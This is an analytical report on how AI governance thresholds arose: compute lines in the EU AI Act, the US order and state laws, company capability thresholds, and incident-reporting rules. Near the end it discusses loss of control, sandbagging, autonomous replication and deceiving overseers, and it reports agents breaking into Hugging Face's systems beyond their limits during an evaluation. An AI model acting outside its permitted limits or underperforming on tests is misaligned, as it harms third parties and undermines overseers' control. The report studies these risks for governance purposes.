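The revocation is the most interesting part of this history for Schelling's theory because legislators kept using the number after the order lost its legal force. This is roughly what Lewis's account of precedent would predict. Legislators may also have kept the number because companies had already prepared to report at that level, or because a familiar federal figure was easier to defend against lobbyists.

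### How European negotiators arrived at 10²⁵

The AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", including testing, risk mitigation and incident reporting. Negotiators agreed on how to identify these models in late 2023, under heavy pressure. Google (2023) had told them in October that compute thresholds were unsuitable. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) reported in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Germany and France, with Italy's support, resisted the extra duties in November to spare their own AI companies.

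According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators debated thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations before settling on 10²⁵. A compromise text described in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) automatically classified every model above 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk. In the final law, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest (*Article 51*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

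The European Commission explained that the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training one at this level cost tens of millions of euros. It told journalists at the time that this was only an initial threshold, TechCrunch reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Capturing the most advanced models left little choice among powers of ten, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered nothing then on the market, while 10²⁵ covered GPT-4 and a few others. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that even 10²⁵ was too high, because only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models passed it.

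Negotiation within a range set by the models of the day is therefore the best explanation for the 10²⁵ threshold. Both ends of the recorded range are powers of ten, so a focal point may have narrowed the options before bargaining began.

A second European threshold gives clearer evidence of this rounding. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission then dropped several reference models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. The remaining eight had used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10²³. The Commission raised the threshold to the next power of ten rather than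 setting it at the median.

This fits the prediction that thresholds on a continuous scale settle on round numbers. But officials would have reason to round even if they weren't trying to match anyone, because eight rough estimates don't justify a second digit.

### Why two round numbers survived

| Rule | Line, in operations | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Revoked in January 2025 |
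| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Up from 10²² in the draft |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025 |

The European negotiators reached their deal less than six weeks after the American order. The order had already set a round, public and official number, but the negotiators chose a different one, so precedent and roundness were not enough to produce a shared threshold.

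Part of the explanation is that the two thresholds had different purposes. The American order was meant to give the government early notice of models that did not yet exist, while the AI Act was meant to regulate the leading models already on sale. In 2023, a threshold that served one purpose well could not serve the other.

The two governments also had little to lose by choosing different thresholds. In the game between laboratories A and B, neither gained anything if their choices differed. A mismatch between compute thresholds matters less, because every model above 10²⁶ FLOP is also above 10²⁵. A developer whose model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls under both sets of rules, and one whose model used 5 × 10²⁵ falls only under Europe's, but neither faces contradictory orders. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the European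 rules and the American order as overlapping, with different initial thresholds.

The two sides did come to use the same unit, so a developer can compare one estimate of training compute with both thresholds and get most of the benefit of a common definition. But the counting rules may differ in detail, and a model near a threshold could be above it under one set of rules and below it under the other.

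Changing either number would also help some companies and hurt others. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would free it from the extra duties. If the Commission raises the threshold, 10²⁶ would be a stronger focal point under Schelling's theory than a figure such as 4 × 10²⁵, even if the smaller increase matches the evidence better.

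### Compute as an early filter

Defenders of compute thresholds cite their timing and low cost, and don't claim that compute measures danger well. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but recommend it as a first filter, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but they are expensive, and compute can help decide which models to test.

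European law uses this early warning. Developers have to plan a large training run and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate compute before they start. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. A university group or small company can tell immediately that it is far below the threshold. The Commission also explains in its guidelines that it does not define general-purpose models by a list of abilities because their abilities and uses are too varied to list precisely.

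Mistakes in a filter matter less if they can be corrected. The AI Act allows corrections in both directions. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, although it can't rely on its own safeguards to escape the classification. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, and its help desk advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. SB 53 has no equivalent. Under its definition, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. Errors in the threshold are therefore more serious under SB 53, because compute is the whole test there and only a first filter under the AI Act.

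### How capable models slip under the line

The most general problem with a compute threshold is that algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an illustrative rate), an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later and would fall below the EU's threshold a year after that. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warned before the law took effect that a compute threshold would decay in this way. A smaller model can also use more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough data. Among the Commission's reference models, one with 600 million parameters had used more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it had trained on about eleven times as much text.

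Whether cheaper models catch up with the leaders depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with those that a developer could train on a small fixed budget. The gap shrinks on validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but grows indefinitely on some other measures. The difference is whether the measure has a ceiling. If a model can eventually help a novice with a pathogen about as well as anyone needs, cheap models will reach that level and a fixed compute threshold will miss them. If more skill always makes an attack more dangerous, the models above the threshold will remain the most worrying, but those below it may still be dangerous enough to warrant concern.

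Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, lets a developer obtain some of the larger model's ability without repeating its training. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might train on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the tokens about 2 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 8 × 10²⁴. This is below the EU's threshold, although training the larger model took 9 × 10²⁵. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5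 million to train.

A finished model can also perform better by reasoning for longer before it answers. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as writing 1,000, but none of it counts as training compute. Here the objection is hard to answer, because two companies can get different abilities from the same model by using different amounts of compute to run it.

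Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is a bigger problem for the formula than for the laws. SB 53 expressly counts the compute used for it, and the EU's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of practice attempts and then learns from the best trillion. Generating them takes 10²⁵ FLOP and learning from them takes 6 × 10²⁴, which raises the total from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.06 × 10²⁶. This puts the model above the American threshold, but a developer that applied the usual formula only to the original training text would report it as below.

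### Which models crossed the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. In December 2023 Hacker had counted about four at most. The 33 included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B and models from China, France and Saudi Arabia. Epoch gave numerical estimates for 25 of them, and only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, were above the American threshold of 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 was below it, at 6.4 × 10²⁵.

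Some very capable models were probably below both thresholds. Epoch thought this likely of o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding in January 2025, was built on DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, among others, asked what DeepSeek meant for the European threshold.

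These figures predate the leading models of late 2026, and the number of models above each threshold should have risen since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. On that projection, a threshold that once covered only a few leaders will cover a large part of the industry by 2030 unless someone raises it.

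Outsiders also have trouble telling which side of a line a model is on. Many developers do not publish their compute, so Epoch often infers it from test results. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch's method put it at 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU's line of 10²⁵. Epoch listed another 22 models that it believed were under that line but could not be sure about. A regulator with access to company records can make better estimates than a rival can. Compute is therefore harder to observe than the "Big" post assumed, and a poorer basis for the mutual observation that kept Schelling's wartime limits in place.

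### Pressure to raise the European line

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, and Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a review, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. In California, the Department of Technology must assess every year from 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model needs updating.

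Raising the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would solve only one of its two problems. As training budgets grow, more ordinary models cross it, which wastes regulators' attention and burdens smaller companies. Meanwhile, better methods allow models trained with less compute to have dangerous capabilities, and a higher threshold would miss more of these models.

The European threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model could leave the category because its rivals had improved, even if it remained as useful to an attacker as before. Removing it is reasonable if society has adapted in the meantime, for example by fixing the software flaws the model could find, but less reasonable if the model could help with biological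 weapons, because defences against those may take many years to build.

There is little evidence so far that developers train just below a line to avoid it. Epoch's list starts at 10²⁵, so it cannot show whether models cluster below that point. It includes six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, among them Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, whose developers evidently did not stop short of the line. However, many of these models came out before the European duties applied, when developers had less reason to avoid the line than they do now. A developer could lawfully stay under it by using distillation, fewer active parameters or more reasoning at run time, among other methods. The 30% margin of error also helps, because a good-faith estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ would be within it even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10²⁵.

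## Capability categories in company safety policies, 2023–2026

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not which capabilities to look for. AI companies have tried to specify these in safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These capability thresholds track danger more directly than compute does, but they are harder to use as a shared standard. Two amounts of compute are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether "significant" help with a weapon in one policy means the same as "meaningful" help in another.

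### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The company promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model gained a certain dangerous ability, and it numbered these sets as AI Safety Levels. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish thresholds for severe risks. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the commitments left companies free to choose the type of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum published papers on compute thresholds in 2024 and on capability thresholds in 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting similar policies.

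Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their early policies. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. It also added a threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, kept only three "tracked" categories, and put autonomous replication among its "research" categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the research categories as risks that OpenAI does not yet understand or test well enough.

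Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to apply the required safeguards whatever its rivals did. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to by itself. Some of its promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models if necessary.

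This resembles the earlier game between a strict and a loose definition, but the promise works only with a shared definition. Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A competitor may never test its models against that threshold, or may keep the result secret.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) overlap more in subject than in wording. This report takes the wording of OpenAI's High thresholds from ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

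| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Categories** | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| **Level names** | None for future capabilities | High and Critical |
| **Biological threshold** | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
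| **Cyber threshold** | None | Critical: working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, without human help; or new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction |
| **AI research threshold** | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
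| **What crossing one triggers** | Safeguards that vary by threshold, and published analysis of the risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |

Other developers use different names and thresholds. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Meta's February 2025 framework used the words "high" and "critical", as OpenAI does, but a critical risk meant that Meta would stop development. In August 2025, xAI set a limit that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests. A Chinese framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk.

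Companies' categories of dangerous capability are more alike than their names suggest. The OECD's account of discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris reports that developers often set thresholds for three groups of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; and AI autonomy. Anthropic is an important exception because its policy has no threshold for cyberattack, although in April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic handles some other risks through separate policies, so the missing threshold does not mean that it ignores hacking. But the policy gives rivals no definition of dangerous cyber capability to adopt.

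### How much help, and compared with what

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask whether a model could help someone with basic training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's threshold is "significant" help with making or using the weapon, while OpenAI's is "meaningful" help and covers only making it. Neither company quantifies its term.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ in the baselines they set. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons. For new kinds of weapon, it asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

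As an invented example, suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the best models of 2023, and 25% with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than with the 2023 models. Two companies using different baselines could run the same experiment, get the same result and disagree in good faith about whether the model is dangerous.

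A fixed baseline year has one advantage over comparing a model with whatever is already on the market. With a market comparison, if each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, none of them may ever cross the threshold, even if the increases add up to something dangerous. Any fixed year would prevent this, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little by agreeing on one. A focal point could help them choose, but OpenAI itself uses 2021 for weapons and 2024 for AI research.

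The thresholds for AI research differ more widely. A model would meet OpenAI's High threshold if it helped each researcher as much as a strong engineer working as their assistant. It would meet Anthropic's if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic defines doubling as fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is 9 times, and at double speed it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. The two companies' thresholds differ partly because High is the lower of OpenAI's two levels. Even so, a model could reach High at OpenAI while falling far short of Anthropic's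 threshold, so a report that either company had crossed its AI research threshold would mean little without the threshold's wording.

Anthropic split its research threshold in two in March 2025 and revised the definition again in April and July 2026, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Biological thresholds are hard to apply too. When it released version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had mostly not created the consensus about risk it had hoped for. Its models pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. A large trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

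Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025, as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly tightened security around a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Both companies have thus treated being unable to rule out a dangerous capability as a threshold, and they may agree more closely in this practice than in any of their written definitions. They don't always follow it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold, but it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

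### Why the policies name the same weapons

Chemical and biological weapons were an obvious place to start. International treaties ban both, governments employ specialists to assess them, and legislators already understand why they are dangerous. A developer choosing categories in 2023 could expect its rivals and regulators to think of them too.

A later change suggests that salience was not the only reason some dangers were given thresholds. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used the category "CBRN", a standard military and emergency-planning term for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version names only chemical and biological weapons. Of the four, OpenAI also tracks only those two, and it lists nuclear and radiological risks among its research categories. If familiarity alone had decided which dangers get a threshold, nuclear weapons would have one.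 The companies probably adopted the standard group and then set aside the weapons where they thought a model would add the least risk.

Copying explains the form of the policies better than it explains their content. The idea of tying safeguards to a model's tested abilities did not come from existing law. Anthropic says that it hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and its rivals may already have been drafting their own frameworks. Still, they could read Anthropic's policy before they published theirs, so they were not guessing in Schelling's sense.

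No company in the comparison above has copied Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" label, and Anthropic itself has stopped using the levels to define future thresholds. Companies may be reluctant to use a competitor's label because doing so shows that the competitor came first. Unlike a laboratory in the mixed-motive game, a company here could adopt the shared idea in its own words and lose very little.

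Shared staff and advisers are another likely cause of the similarity. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and ARC Evals had tested models from both companies before either published a policy. People who had discussed the same dangers for years would have produced similar lists without trying to. The summits came too late to explain the first policies, but the Seoul commitments probably explain why so many other companies wrote one. Those companies had promised to publish thresholds and already had three examples to follow, so they had little reason to invent new categories.

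Independent convergence is therefore the least supported of the four routes. Salience may have influenced which dangers the first authors chose, while copying, common advisers and public commitments spread those choices.

### What experts wanted from a threshold

Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI experts in September and October 2024, in a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part. Each rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

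| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Countries should harmonise thresholds | 1.14 |
| Different capabilities need different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
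| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted common thresholds that outsiders could check, but cared much less whether those thresholds were numerical. They preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds (1.13 against 0.28). On Schelling's account, these preferences are awkward to combine, because a number is often the easiest threshold for outsiders to check and for countries to share.

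Private-sector respondents differed from the rest on some points that affect a shared definition. They were less inclined to agree that a company should tell an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33), and less worried about the limits of current tests (0.67 against 1.46). The answers are two years old, and most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

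The survey also cannot show whether there is a focal point, an obvious definition to converge on. Like the "pickers" in the laboratory experiments, respondents gave their own preferences and were not asked to name the threshold they expected other experts to name. Schelling's proposed contest over nuclear limits would work here too. Safety staff at several companies would each write down one biological threshold, and their answers would show whether a focal point exists.

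The Paris discussions are weaker evidence of opinion but show more clearly how companies and officials talk to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. Many regulators would like a threshold of the kind aviation has. American rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Some participants doubted that anyone could yet set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its thresholds began.

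The participants who noted how similar the companies' categories were also warned against groupthink and against applying one standard of proof to every category. Harm from autonomous AI lacks the long record that cybercrime has. The OECD's account does not give the number of people who held each view.

### Whether "Critical" can become a shared rating

OpenAI first used its highest level, Critical, when it rated its Astra model. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1.

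OpenAI had evidence from tests and from trials run by experts. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. When experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

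Crossing the threshold delayed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security requirements, added monitoring and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the result, which is the arrangement the surveyed experts trusted least.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. The report describes tests on a simulated company network that had stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute said the results showed a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

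Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute switched the models' safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" using unknown flaws, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad instruction. A result from one simulated network is evidence for the second ability, but much weaker evidence for the first.

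Even so, outsiders can now compare OpenAI's rating with a test result that the company did not produce. The rating also has the advantage of being the only proposal, since Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The institute expects to test other companies' models. If it tests them all on the same network, a regulator could identify which ones perform as well as a model that OpenAI rated Critical, whether or not their developers use that term.

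The developers have less reason to use the term "Critical" themselves. A company that applied it to its own model would invite questions about why it had not paused work as OpenAI did. The term would also carry different duties in different policies. Meta, for example, used it in 2025 to mean that development must stop. Outside testers also already have their own scales. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* sorts its hacking challenges into four grades. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. A reader could therefore conclude that the model had reached the top of OpenAI's scale but not of Irregular's.

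The test may therefore be a better focal point than the label. "Many", "hardened" and "novel" are all open to argument, but whether a model takes over the network is a yes-or-no question that an outside body can settle by observation. However, a test becomes outdated quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's earlier network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, according to the institute. Eight months later, two models completed a harder network in every attempt. A law that named either network would soon cover most new models, and someone would then have to decide whether the danger had spread or the test had become too easy.

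### Dangers that no weapons treaty describes

Companies agree much less about loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Anthropic's closest threshold to this covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive systems, and that can act secretly well enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. OpenAI treats autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) as subjects for research. Google DeepMind assesses abilities that could help a model "undermine human control".

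Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some concern control and others oversight. Several imply that people could never regain control, but the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. Two people could therefore use different published definitions to classify the same incident, one as a loss of control and the other as an ordinary malfunction.

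Stix and colleagues classified 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe they would be and how hard they would be to stop. They proposed three degrees: deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The scheme would help people describe an event. It is less useful as a threshold because it sorts outcomes, while a developer needs to know before release whether a model could cause one.

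Their practical advice is based on where people use the system, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do, rather than on measurements of the model's abilities. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on reliance and access. These factors may be a more promising basis for a common definition than the phrase "loss of control". For example, a company can check whether an AI system has permission to change the training of its successor and give a yes-or-no answer, though rivals cannot check that answer unless the company lets in an auditor.

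There is some evidence that familiar categories have crowded out the others. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists agreed on five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. Two covered serious autonomous cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The other three covered an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving its designers or regulators. Over the next thirteen months, Anthropic and OpenAI both left autonomous replication without its own threshold.

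OpenAI also dropped persuasion in 2025. Its first framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The company said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review by thezvi, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". It also reported that OpenAI's o3 model recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a subject for research.

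*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the policies also miss dangers that fall between categories. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might escape from its developer but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. The policies have a separate trigger for each hazard, and companies don't know what the others would do once a trigger was met. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios. The paper relies on argument and comparisons with other industries, and does not include a survey of companies or a test of the registry. It also argues that companies need compatible procedures rather than identical ones, which may be achievable even if they never share one definition.

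The best defence of the familiar categories is that people can test for them. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists OpenAI's five criteria for the risks it tracks, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. If nobody can measure a threshold, a company can't clearly tell when to act, and critics can't clearly identify a breach. Arguing over an unmeasurable threshold, such as whether a model seeks power, may also take time that would be better spent checking whether the model can design a pathogen.

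This defence works well for cyberattack, where a model either breaks in or does not. It works less well for biological weapons. Anthropic's tests could neither establish the danger nor rule it out, yet nobody has proposed dropping that category. Companies evidently accept poor measurement when a danger is familiar and severe enough. Testability also depends on effort. The UK institute built its hardest test network within eight months of a model beating the previous one, and researchers might make similar progress on tests for deception or sabotage if policies created the same demand for them. If companies leave a danger off the list because no good test exists, researchers are less likely to build one.

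The events of 2026 support both sides. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were acting outside their limits, but they were also hacking, so OpenAI could respond through its cyber category. Its safeguards for a Critical model now have to cover attacks that the model starts on its own as well as those that a criminal directs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) nevertheless concluded in August that the company needed to go beyond its existing framework. The cyber category helped because the agents had broken into another company's computers. It would have helped much less if they had quietly distorted the results of OpenAI's own safety research.

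## Legal definitions and incident reporting categories, 2025–2026

Company safety policies describe similar dangers in different words. A law can give every developer the same definitions, and each can see that its rivals must follow them too. California, New York and the European Union have all defined which AI incidents a developer must report. Their definitions partly overlap, and most of the overlap comes from copying.

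### How a public rule can coordinate people

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that a law can change behaviour simply by making one outcome stand out. Suppose two drivers reach a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Each wants to go first, but would rather wait than crash. A bystander steps into the road and waves one of them through. The bystander can't punish anyone, but both drivers have a reason to obey. The driver who was waved through will probably go, so the other does better to wait. McAdams thought legal rules often work the same way, because they are public and people expect each other to know them.

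McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the idea in 2005 with a game of the same structure. Players tended to reach the outcome that a message highlighted, even when they could see that a mechanical device had chosen the message at random. Focal points worked better here than in Crawford and colleagues' test with the labels X and Y, perhaps because the message indicated who should give way.

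McAdams was not writing about AI incidents, but the decision to report one has some of the same structure. As an invented example, suppose a developer has had an incident that may or may not qualify. Reporting it costs 3 in bad publicity if rivals report such incidents too, and 8 if they don't. If the developer stays silent, the incident leaks half the time. A leak costs 10 if rivals have been reporting, because the silence then looks like concealment, and 6 if they haven't. Silence therefore costs 5 or 3 on average. Everyone reporting is an equilibrium, and so is everyone staying silent. A developer that expects its rivals to report with probability *q* should report if

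8 − 5*q* < 3 + 2*q*, or *q* > 5/7,

which is about 71%. A clear public definition could raise developers' confidence in each other above that level without any enforcement.

Penalties may also explain why companies obey these laws. In this example, a fine of 4 for every concealed incident that leaks would lower the required confidence to 43%. Only a fine above 10 would make reporting worthwhile for a developer that was sure its rivals would stay silent, so smaller fines work only in combination with expectations about what rivals will do. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers it applies to. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so penalties may explain much more of what companies do there.

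Governments can also coordinate around a legal rule. In 1993 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast studied how members of the European Community, who all wanted a common market, settled on one way to organise it. The European Court of Justice had ruled in 1979 that Germany could not ban a French liqueur, cassis de Dijon, for containing too little alcohol. The European Commission turned the ruling into a general principle that a product lawfully sold in one member state could normally be sold in the others. Garrett and Weingast called this a constructed focal point, because an institution had made one option obvious when several would have worked. The principle also helped governments agree on what counted as cheating.

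Bargaining power is a rival explanation. Even if a court makes a rule prominent, powerful governments may accept it only because it suits them. Garrett himself had argued in 1992 that the internal market's rules reflected the preferences of its most powerful members, France and Germany.

A rule has to be public for everyone to coordinate around it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that leading AI companies had agreed to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but that the Trump administration did not plan to publish it. The unpublished parts include the thresholds and which models the framework covers. Those companies can coordinate around the framework, but other developers can't match its thresholds without seeing them.

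### Deaths, damage and deadlines

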